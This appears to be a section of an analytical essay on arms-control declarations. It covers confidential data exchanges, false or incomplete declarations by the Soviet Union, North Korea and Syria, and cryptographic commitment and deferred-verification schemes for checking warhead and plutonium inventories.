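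Matthew Bunn, an American expert whose views Hafemeister summarises, blames both countries. He cites Russia's long tradition of secrecy, American reluctance to open facilities to Russians, and the lack of any serious strategic or financial incentive for Moscow. The National Academies note that even close allies do not share every kind of nuclear secret. They add that aid created a difficulty, because the United States paid most of the cost of joint programmes and its officials sought access to Russian sites to oversee the spending.

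In another case, money helped bring access. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel that Russia would make from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. According to Hafemeister, an advance payment of $100 million helped persuade Russia to accept closer monitoring, and the Americans could make up to 24 inspections a year. The deal suggests that Moscow would give up some secrecy in return for something it wanted. But it covered material Russia was selling, so it doesn't prove that a similar payment would have persuaded Russia to disclose the size of its arsenal.

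Blackwill (1996), in *Arms Control and the U.S.-Russian Relationship*, warned that Washington could not sustain a policy of wanting to secure Russia's nuclear material more than Russia did. The data exchange had the same weakness. Confidentiality removed the objection that third parties might learn too much, which mattered mainly to the United States. Russia's main objections were to what Washington itself would learn and how little Moscow would get in return, and confidentiality did not remove those.

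In March 1997 the presidents agreed that a future treaty, START III, would include measures to make strategic warhead stocks more transparent. The Belfer Center's *Controlling Warheads and Fissile Materials* lists this among five steps that the two governments had accepted in principle since 1994, and reports that Russia had cancelled further talks on most of them. Disputes over missile defence then blocked START III, and the treaty that the two countries signed in 2002 did not require them to exchange stockpile totals.

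### Exchanges that did take place

States have had more success exchanging other kinds of information. The table compares four arrangements, and only the one between India and Pakistan keeps all declared information from the public.

| Exchange | What states declare | Who receives the details | What the public sees | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, since 1992 | Location of nuclear installations | The other government | That the exchange took place | None |
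| SALT II data base, 1979 | Number of launchers and heavy bombers | Everyone | All the figures | None |
| New START, 2011–2023 | Each missile, launcher and bomber, with its location | The other government | Totals | Up to 18 a year, until 2020 |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material at each facility | The IAEA | Summaries and general conclusions | Routine |

#### India and Pakistan

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange the latitude and longitude of these sites every 1 January so that each knows which sites not to attack. The agreement covers power and research reactors, plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and other places with nuclear fuel or significant amounts of radioactive material. The exchange of 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, and came less than eight months after the two countries fought for four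 days.

Neither government publishes the lists, and nobody inspects the sites. In the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant. Listing a site brings a promise of protection, but it also tells the rival where the site is, so the owner of a secret site may prefer to rely on concealment. If the rival already knows about the site, listing it reveals almost nothing. The lists are therefore likely to be most complete for the sites the other side has already found.

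The lists don't have to be complete to be useful. A commander who receives a list of 20 sites knows 20 places he must not bomb, even if there are really 22. The lists also leave out how many warheads or how much material either country has, which avoids the risk that a declared total would start a race for superiority.

#### SALT II

During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ended in 1972, Soviet negotiators worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces. A Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his own civilian colleagues. Confidentiality in this case served partly to keep secrets within the Soviet government.

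For SALT II, the second treaty, the United States insisted on an agreed data base, and the Soviet Union supplied its own figures for the first time. *Transparency in Russian–US nuclear relations* describes data exchanges of this period as supplementing remote monitoring by satellite and other means. As of 1 November 1978, the Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The American total was 2,284.

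Washington probably learned little from these figures, because its satellites could already count launchers and bombers. The figures were useful because both governments had accepted the same categories and starting point. The treaty would eventually have limited each side to 2,250 launchers and bombers, so by its own count the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254. The chief Soviet negotiator is said to have told an American counterpart that the data base had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The treaty never entered into force, but the two countries built on the precedent in their later missile treaties, whose data they also made public.

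#### New START

New START, the treaty on long-range weapons that took effect in 2011, kept more information secret than its predecessor. Twice a year, Russia and the United States gave each other detailed data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, each identified by its own number. They notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They published totals, but neither could release the other's detailed data without its consent.

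The private data helped each side decide what to check. If Russia reported that it had moved a bomber from one base to another, the United States could look for it with a satellite or choose that base for an inspection. Other countries saw only the totals, but they knew that each rival was checking the other's detailed data.

Inspections stopped in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. An American who had worked with the Russian defence ministry for almost 20 years told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that Russia then "refused to resume inspections". The two governments still kept exchanging data and notifications for almost three years. Satellite images could still be used to check this information on silos, submarines and bombers, but they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile.

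That weakness mattered because Russia was so close to the limit. In September 2022 it declared 1,549 deployed warheads under a limit of 1,550. The number would still have been a useful guide to the size of the force if it was wrong by fifty, but an undercount of two would have made it useless as evidence that Russia was keeping to the treaty.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped supplying data and most notifications but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in response, although that May it published its totals for March, including 1,419 deployed warheads. Russia did not publish its totals. The public totals had depended on the private exchange, so they ended when it did.

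In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did too, but the offer did not restore inspections or the exchange of data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, remains in force. Those warnings reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they don't reveal how many weapons either side has. Governments have to rely on their own intelligence for that, and the public on estimates such as Kristensen and Korda's.

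#### An institution as the recipient

A state can also confide in an institution instead of a rival. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the agency must protect commercial secrets and other confidential information, and it may not pass what it learns to any other state. Within the agency, only officials who need the details for their work may see them, and its governing board may receive specific information when necessary. The agency can publish summaries of the material under inspection if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

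Other states therefore receive a judgement instead of the data. Brazil, for instance, can learn whether the IAEA thinks Japan's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use without seeing Japan's accounts. This protects companies and lets a state tell the agency more than it would tell a competitor. But other governments can't repeat the calculations, so they have to trust the inspectors' skill and independence. The arrangement also works partly because the agency can inspect, since an institution that received unverified figures and kept them secret could confirm only that it had received them.

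The IAEA would have difficulty receiving details of nuclear arsenals because many of its staff come from states that have promised not to acquire such weapons. Fetter suggests limiting the agency to material in forms that reveal no military secrets, or creating a separate inspectorate whose staff come only from the nuclear powers but report to the agency's director general. Direct exchanges between the nuclear powers would protect their designs more easily, but he warns that other states might see these powers as a cabal accountable to nobody else.

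## Declarations that were false or incomplete

India and Pakistan each reportedly left an enrichment plant off their first list of nuclear sites, but they continued to exchange lists. Other omissions have done more harm. Since the 1980s, several governments have filed false or incomplete declarations about biological, nuclear and chemical weapons. Their rivals noticed some of the gaps within months, but learned what others concealed only after a government fell.

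### The biological weapons returns

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect. In September 1986 its members agreed, as a confidence-building measure, to report to each other every year on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and contacts between scientists. In 1991 they added vaccine plants, defensive research and any offensive programme since 1946.

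The returns go to the other members, and many governments choose not to publish theirs. Until the late 2010s, fewer than half of the members filed a return in a typical year. In recent years, a little over half of the nearly 190 members have filed.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987, while it was running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. The Soviet declarations disclosed no offensive work.

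Western governments already had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 at least 66 people had died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American officials raised the matter privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied everything. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia acknowledged in its return for that year that an offensive programme had continued until March 1992.

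The earlier declarations contributed little to this discovery. States did not have to say on the 1987 forms whether they had a weapons programme, and plague research needs the same sealed rooms whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. A Soviet official could therefore describe a building accurately without revealing its purpose. Satellite images would have shown the building where he said it was, so they would not have contradicted him.

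The form that members added in 1991 was more useful because it covered past programmes, which gave Yeltsin's government a place to make its admission. But that admission was probably incomplete too. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described a larger programme than Russia had declared. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit each other's sites, but they never settled the terms for entering Russia's military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

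### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories* recounts that North Korea declared it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. The batch contained 84 grams, about 2 or 3 per cent of what a typical weapon needs. The rest of the reactor's first load of fuel was supposedly still inside.

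Inspectors measured the plutonium and took samples of the waste from the separation plant. They could compare the two for the following reasons.

1. The plutonium that forms in a reactor is at first plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of this plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240.
2. The share of plutonium-240 therefore rises with the time the fuel has spent in the reactor.
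3. Chemical separation does not sort one plutonium isotope from another. The plutonium that a plant recovers from a batch of fuel should have the same share of plutonium-240 as the traces it leaves in the waste.

Plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of the plutonium that North Korea presented, but only about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste. So the waste must have contained plutonium from at least one other batch, which had spent less time in a reactor.

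This result exposed the false declaration but could not show how much plutonium was missing. Suppose that there was one undeclared batch of $m$ grams, that its share of plutonium-240 was $x$ per cent, that the plant lost the same fraction of both batches to waste, and that the waste was well mixed. Then

$$\frac{84\times 2.4+mx}{84+m}=2.25,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{12.6}{2.25-x}.$$

| Plutonium-240 in the undeclared batch | Size of the undeclared batch |
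|---|---|
| 2.00 per cent | 50 grams |
| 2.20 per cent | 252 grams |
| 2.24 per cent | 1,260 grams |

A small change in an unknown percentage makes the estimate of the hidden batch 25 times larger. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, but it could not have worked that out from this one comparison. The extra plutonium might have come from the Yongbyon reactor, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both, and the agency never fully reconstructed the history.

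Inspectors also dated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. If $t$ is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

$$2^{t/14.3}-1,$$

which is 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not only in 1990.

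The agency was able to find the contradiction within months because North Korea had made a precise claim and then allowed inspectors to take samples. If North Korea had declared only that it had "a small amount" of plutonium from past experiments, the same samples would not have contradicted the declaration.

North Korea did not correct its declaration after it was caught lying. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about how long each rod had been inside, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. A state that studied this episode might decide to declare less or keep inspectors away from its waste.

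Evidence of a false declaration may survive in the waste. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories* describes a simplified, hypothetical case in which a state declares one reactor campaign and hides an earlier one that made weapon-grade plutonium. By analysing several isotopes in the mixed waste, inspectors could in principle recover the date of each campaign and how long the fuel had been in the reactor. The case uses calculated measurements, which are easier to interpret than samples from a real tank, but inspectors could try the method on a new North Korean declaration if they ever regained access.

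### American and Soviet chemical weapons

In September 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze met in Wyoming and signed a memorandum on chemical weapons. It provided for an exchange of general data, followed by detailed inventories and trial inspections. The arrangement closely resembled the confidential exchange that Washington later proposed for nuclear warheads.

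The two sides exchanged general data by the end of 1989. The Soviet Union declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 30,000. The detailed exchange and the inspections did not take place until 1994. By then, a Russian chemist had given the Americans reason to doubt the figures.

In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked at the main state institute for chemical weapons, and his colleague Lev Fedorov revealed in a Moscow newspaper that Russia had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. American officials complained that the data Russia supplied that year left out its work on the new agents, and questioned its list of production plants.

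Trial inspections could not settle the dispute, because inspectors visited sites their hosts had declared. The parties also disagreed about what belonged in the declaration. A stockpile of old mustard gas clearly belonged, but a few kilograms of a new agent in a laboratory might count as research.

The same problem continued after the memorandum, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy them. Russia again declared about 40,000 tonnes, and by September 2017 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, had confirmed that all of it was destroyed. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied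 responsibility.

If Russia had hidden 40 kilograms of Novichok, its declared total would have been wrong by only one part in a million. An omission that small would hardly affect the threat of large-scale chemical warfare, but it could hide enough poison for assassinations. How much a gap matters therefore depends on what a rival fears. The exchange could not have reassured anyone that Russia had no new agents, but it did give the two countries common categories and practice in inspection before the convention took effect.

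### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* cites death tolls ranging from 1,144 to 1,466. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a US-Russian agreement, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September and declared its stockpile.

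Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was about a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*, so anyone who compared the total with existing estimates would have thought Syria surprisingly frank. Foreign governments took most of the chemicals away in 2014 and destroyed them. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that year that the agreement had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons.

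The OPCW's own specialists were less sure. From 2014 they compared the declaration with documents, interviews and samples, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times as they asked questions. In 2014, for example, Syria added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. The specialists raised 26 issues and resolved seven in twelve years. The unresolved issues involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

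Later attacks gave stronger evidence. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found impurities in the sarin that matched a precursor from Syria's stock. They could make the comparison because Syria had handed over that precursor under its declaration. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three other attacks in March 2017, along with any weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights in the organisation.

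Inspectors had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but they had not found the missing weapons. They could do so only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government offered to cooperate, and even then it took 17 months. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Assad had declared 26 locations, but inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and concluded that at least four sites might need to be declared. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

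That May a team searched several undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country and found dozens of bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces dropped on Latamneh in 2017 and 25 rockets like those they fired at Ghouta. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed the organisation's view since 2014 that the regime had withheld information.

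The new government then amended the declaration it had inherited. It added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions in June 2026, according to the foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, and in early November its team identified what it believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, reported both on 24 November, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

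Much of the search remains to be done. Inspectors face landmines and damaged buildings, and Assad's officials hid or destroyed many records. Syrian diplomats say that Israeli air strikes have at times stopped the work completely. Material can also disappear before anyone examines it. Early in 2026, Syria's army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the government had reported to the OPCW.

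Despite the recovered bombs, Russia's ambassador to the UN said in September 2026 that he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Russia was Assad's ally, so its doubts are not surprising. Syria's new rulers also have an interest in blaming the old ones, since their cooperation helped restore the country's full rights in July. But the OPCW had found the declaration incomplete for a decade before they took power.

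Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete, but it probably did more good than harm, mainly because inspectors could destroy what Syria had declared without knowing what it had left out. The declaration helped Assad avoid air strikes and let foreign politicians announce a success while he kept weapons that his forces probably used again. But it also led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that would otherwise have stayed in a country at civil war. And it created obligations that outlived the regime, so the new government had to correct an existing record rather than negotiate a new agreement.

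### Pledges without a starting figure

In January 1992 Yeltsin extended the pledges on short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had made the year before. His promises included eliminating a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for its aircraft. Fetter notes that none of these pledges was legally binding.

In this case the starting figure was missing, not false. Suppose Russia now has 1,000 tactical warheads for its aircraft. If it had 2,000 in 1992, it kept Yeltsin's promise to halve them. If it had 1,500, it should now have only 750, so it has 250 too many. Without the 1992 figure, a rival could not determine which was true, even with an exact count today.

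The CIA estimated that between 5,000 and 15,000 Russian warheads were due for destruction, so if Russia destroyed 8,000, it may have done far more than it promised or only about half. In 2004 American officials complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges. Russia rejected the charge, and neither government could prove its case from agreed figures.

The pledges still helped get thousands of weapons out of the field at a dangerous time, and by May 1992 the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia. Waiting for an agreed inventory could have delayed these withdrawals for years. But a confidential exchange of starting totals, even unverified ones, would have let American officials later ask whether particular figures were false, instead of arguing about how many warheads the promise had covered.

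### How the gaps came to light

The table measures each delay from the date of the declaration, so some of the deceptions lasted longer than it shows. The Soviet Union, for example, had been violating the biological weapons treaty since 1975, and Pasechnik exposed its programme 14 years later.

| Case | What first gave strong evidence of a gap | Delay | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological returns, 1987 | A defector | About 2 years | What Russia's military laboratories did |
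| Soviet chemical data, 1989 | A chemist who went to the press | Under 3 years | Work on new agents |
| Pledges on tactical weapons, 1991–92 | Nothing conclusive | Over 30 years so far | Whether Russia kept its promises |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | Inspectors' samples | A few months | How much it had separated |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Inspectors' questions and samples, then a search under a new government | About 1 year for the first gaps, over 12 for the hidden munitions | 19 of 26 issues, as of May 2026 |

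Inspectors in North Korea and Syria quickly found gaps in the declarations by comparing them with physical samples. But the samples did not lead them to the hidden material. In Syria, they found weapons after a new government helped them search. In North Korea, where the same government has stayed in power, they never established how much plutonium it had hidden.

Rivals who could not take samples depended on insiders. Pasechnik and Mirzayanov knew what the declarations left out because they had worked on it. A secret programme that employs thousands of scientists is more likely to produce such a witness than one that employs fifty, but Russia's prosecution of Mirzayanov may deter others from coming forward.

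Honest corrections can also be large. The United States stated in 1996 that 1.1 tonnes of plutonium had gone into the waste at its Hanford site, but a 2011 estimate put the amount at 4 tonnes, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories*. The difference is enough plutonium for about 720 to 970 weapons. If North Korea made a similar correction, few outsiders would attribute it to poor measurement. But if governments punish each other for correcting declarations, they all have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

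### The lies nobody has found

These cases can't show how often states lie, because they include only the lies that someone discovered. Governments have filed well over a thousand biological weapons returns since 1987, and few have been proven to contain lies. That could mean that most are honest, or that hardly anyone can check them.

The record also makes discovery look faster than it is. At the 3 per cent yearly risk of exposure used earlier, about 60 of 100 lies told in the same year would come to light within 30 years. If $q$ is the yearly chance of exposure and $n$ the number of years so far, the average delay among the exposed lies is

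$$\frac{1}{q}-\frac{n(1-q)^n}{1-(1-q)^n},$$

which is about 13 years. A historian who studied only those 60 would conclude that a lie usually lasts a little over a decade. The true average for all 100 is 33 years, because 40 of them are still secret.

Some lies are more likely to be exposed than others, which makes the bias worse. When the Soviet Union collapsed and Assad fled, others gained access to their archives, scientists and bunkers. Governments that have stayed in power, kept their programmes small and never admitted inspectors are much less likely to appear in the record.

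Rivals can make the opposite mistake and reject a true declaration. In December 2002 Iraq told UN inspectors that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States called the declaration false and invaded the following March, but its investigators later found no stockpiles. Iraq's earlier lies had made the disbelief reasonable. Until 1995 it had denied making biological weapons, although inspectors could not account for tonnes of imported nutrients for growing bacteria. Showing inspectors empty buildings in 2002 could not prove that Iraq had no weapons elsewhere.

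## Committing to a declaration now and checking it later

When Yeltsin promised in 1992 to halve Russia's tactical warheads for aircraft, he gave no starting figure, so nobody can now establish whether Russia kept the promise. He may have thought the figure too sensitive to share. Using cryptography, a state can fix such a figure today, keep it secret for as long as it likes, and later reveal it with proof that it has not changed.

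### How a commitment works

A cryptographic commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short code. The same message always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different code. With a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a message from its code or to find two messages with the same code.

A state could commit to a list of its warheads as follows.

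1. It writes one entry for each warhead, giving its type, serial number and location.
2. It adds a different random number to each entry.
3. It puts each entry, with its random number, through the hash function.
4. It gives the codes to its rival and keeps the entries and random numbers secret.
5. Later, it reveals a chosen entry and its random number. The rival puts them through the same function and checks that the result matches the code it already has.

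Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, give the example of a missile silo listed as "Silo D-96". This entry, joined to the random number 8096460246, produces a code that begins 9967533a. If the state later claimed that the entry had said "Silo D-97", the code would not match.

Without random numbers, a rival that knew each entry was one of 300 silo names could compute all 300 codes in an instant and see which ones were on the list. Random numbers prevent this only if they are long enough. The ten-digit numbers in the example are too short for real use, because a computer that tried ten billion combinations a second could test every silo name with every ten-digit number in about five minutes. If each random number had 128 binary digits, the same search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

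Fetter describes an older idea, in which states exchange complete encrypted declarations and hand over the keys in stages, first for national totals, then for figures on each type and facility, and finally for a sample of individual warheads. But the rival would hold the whole encrypted declaration from the start, and a stolen key would open it. A short code is safer to hand over because it doesn't contain the declaration.

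A commitment proves only that a state has not changed its declaration since committing to it. The state can commit to a false list as easily as a true one, so someone still has to check the entries against real objects.

### Spot checks on a sealed list

Inspectors can test a sealed list by choosing entries at random, asking the state to reveal them and visiting the warheads they describe. The state can't correct a false entry after it learns which entries the inspectors have chosen. If a fraction $F$ of the entries is false, $n$ checks will catch at least one with probability $1-(1-F)^n$, the same formula as for Fetter's tagged warheads.

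| False entries | Chance of catching one in 20 checks | In 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 26% | 299 |

A small team can therefore expose a large fraud quickly but will probably miss a small one. The formula assumes a long list. Checks work slightly better on a short list, because each honest entry inspectors rule out raises the share of false entries among the rest. Fetter calculates that if a site has 50 warheads and five are bad, 20 checks will expose the fraud 93 per cent of the time.

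As with the tags, these checks test correctness but not completeness. If a state had 1,200 warheads and accurately listed 1,000 of them, inspectors could visit all 1,000 without learning about the other 200.

The commitment becomes useful if somebody later finds one of the 200 warheads. Without it, the state could say the warhead was in a part of its declaration it had not yet shown, and quietly add it. The commitment would prevent this by requiring an entry whose code matched one its rival already held. But the state could still refuse to answer, and with a simple list of codes, the rival could prove the warhead was missing only by seeing every entry.

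### An escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way to commit to a declaration that can also prove that a site is missing from the declaration. The scheme was meant to help end a dispute between the United States and North Korea. The United States had asked for a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, weapons and materials. To North Korea, such a declaration would also be a list of targets, which the Americans would keep if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a code, short enough to write on a piece of paper, that committed them to the whole declaration.

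The design uses a hash tree, which combines many codes into one. Suppose a state has four sites.

1. It computes a code for each site.
2. It joins the codes for sites 1 and 2 and computes a code for the pair, then does the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. It joins the two pair codes and computes a top code, which is all it hands over.
4. To prove later that site 4 was in the declaration, it reveals the entry for site 4, the code for site 3 and the code for the pair of sites 1 and 2. The rival can then recompute the top code without learning anything about the other three sites.

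For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. That gives

$$7\times 6\times 60^2=151{,}200$$

points, although they expect North Korea to declare only 100 to 200 sites. Every point has its own place in the tree, and the entry for a point without a site records that nothing is there. North Korea could therefore prove that a site was missing from its declaration by opening the one entry where it should have been. It would need to supply only 18 other codes, one for each level of the tree. The empty entries need random numbers too. Otherwise they would all have the same code, and opening one site could reveal whether the point next to it was empty.

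Each entry for a site has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its location and its status, and includes a code for the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea could admit that a building was a warhead store and wait until just before an inspection, months later, to reveal what was in it. The code in the outer layer would stop North Korea from changing the list in the meantime. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it.

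If North Korea updated its declaration regularly, it would sign each new commitment together with the code of the previous one. Changing an old declaration would change its code, which would no longer match the code in the next commitment. Glaser and Philippe point out in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) that such records would later let a state prove the history of a particular warhead. A state could start keeping these records years before it was ready to show them to anyone.

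#### From the code to inspections

Philippe and colleagues imagine that North Korea first agrees to freeze production and leave its weapons where they are, while satellites monitor for movement between sites. It would then reveal sites one at a time for inspection, and each accurate entry would make the rest of the declaration more believable. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would prove whether the site was in its declaration. If it was, both sides would wait for a later inspection, and if it wasn't, inspectors would visit to check that nothing forbidden was happening there.

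How much confidence each inspection adds depends heavily on who chooses the site. Suppose North Korea declares 150 sites and 15 of the entries are false. If inspectors choose 30 at random, they have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. If North Korea chooses, it can show them 30 accurate entries and leave the false ones until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are less sensitive or that the Americans already know about.

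The number of questions about suspected sites would also need a limit, because the United States could otherwise ask about one grid point after another until it had the whole map. And North Korea would learn from every question where the Americans were looking.

Philippe and colleagues say their scheme resolves the deadlock. It would remove the danger of handing over a complete target list at the start, but North Korea would still have to reveal its sites eventually. The scheme also cannot force it to open an entry or admit inspectors, whom it refused to let into two suspected waste sites in 1993.

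A commitment also has to stay secure for as long as the secret matters. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, a once widely used hash function. A state that could do the same might prepare an honest declaration and a false one with the same code, and choose later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, with each side naming one it trusts, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one function does.

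### Deferred verification

An escrow lets a state delay revealing its declaration, but inspectors must eventually visit warhead sites. Under Podvig's deferred verification, they would never have to inspect warheads. He and Joseph Rodgers describe the approach in *Deferred Verification* (2017), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Most of the uncertainty in a plutonium account lies outside the weapons, and a state probably knows the amount in each warhead to within a gram. It could therefore divide its nuclear complex into two segments and treat them differently.

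| | Closed segment | Open segment |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Warheads, their components and other secret material | Civilian material, waste and every plant that can produce fissile material |
| Declaration | An exact total | A best estimate, open to correction |
| Inspection | None until the material leaves | Begins at once |
| New material | Forbidden | Allowed under inspection |

The state would not have to say where its closed sites were or how many warheads it had. It could also mix in other material to protect its secrets. The United States, for example, has published a combined total of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in active weapons and in the weapons and components stored at its Pantex plant in Texas, so nobody can use the total to work out the average amount in an active warhead.

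When the state permanently dismantled a warhead, it would convert the plutonium into a form that revealed nothing about the design. Inspectors could then weigh it directly, without the information barriers that have proved hard to trust. Once the closed segment was empty, the total removed from it should match the original declaration. Inspectors would then enter the empty sites to check that nothing was left.

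#### A worked balance

Suppose a state has produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and used up or thrown away 10, so it should have 90. If it is honest, it might declare 60 tonnes in the closed segment, while inspectors measure 29 in the open one. The inventory difference is

$$90-60-29=1\text{ tonne}.$$

Now suppose it declares 60 tonnes but really has 65 in the closed segment. Inspectors would find only 24 in the open one, and the difference would grow to

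$$90-60-24=6\text{ tonnes}.$$

To hide the extra 5 tonnes, enough for 1,250 to 1,670 weapons, the state would also have to falsify its history. It could claim to have produced 95 tonnes instead of 100, or to have used up 15 tonnes instead of 10. Nuclear archaeology might expose the false production figure, but not the false figure for material used up.

#### The hidden reserve

Glaser and Patton (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, examine this way of cheating, which they call the "closed-segment hedge". A state understates its initial stock and keeps the rest where inspectors cannot go, perhaps for decades. The hidden reserve becomes more valuable as the declared stocks shrink. For example, 5 hidden tonnes add little to a declared 60, but once the declared stock has fallen to 1 tonne, the state has six times as much as its rivals think. They warn that this risk could derail arms control based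 on deferred verification.

Podvig and Rodgers reply that inspectors would have many years to find inconsistencies in the open segment, and that a state that cheated could never be sure its false records would escape detection. They also argue that a state may gain nothing by hiding material in the closed segment, because it must eventually open that segment and inspectors would then find the extra material.

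The second argument works only if the state goes through with the final inspection. A state that wanted a military advantage could halt the process while its rivals had few weapons left, or move its reserve elsewhere before the inspectors arrived. Podvig and Rodgers admit that it is hard to design a way to force a violator to comply. They expect other states to reconsider their own disarmament if a serious discrepancy is found, but by then those states may already have destroyed most of their weapons.

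Glaser and Patton suggest ways to make the reserve harder to keep. A state could declare exact amounts for particular stores within the closed segment, and cameras or other sensors outside could confirm that nothing left them. At Pantex, 40-ton concrete blocks already stand in front of some storage bunkers to keep intruders out. Tethered balloons could monitor a site around the clock. Once only a few closed sites remained, holding perhaps a tonne of material in total, inspectors could monitor everything that crossed their perimeters, much as American inspectors once did at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

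These measures would make it harder to move a hidden stock, but would not reveal one that was never moved. Only better estimates of past production could reveal it before the final inspection, and they would work best on small programmes. Glaser and Patton estimate that graphite samples could confirm North Korea's total plutonium production to within 3 kilograms, about enough for one weapon. For Russia, even a 1 per cent error could hide enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons.

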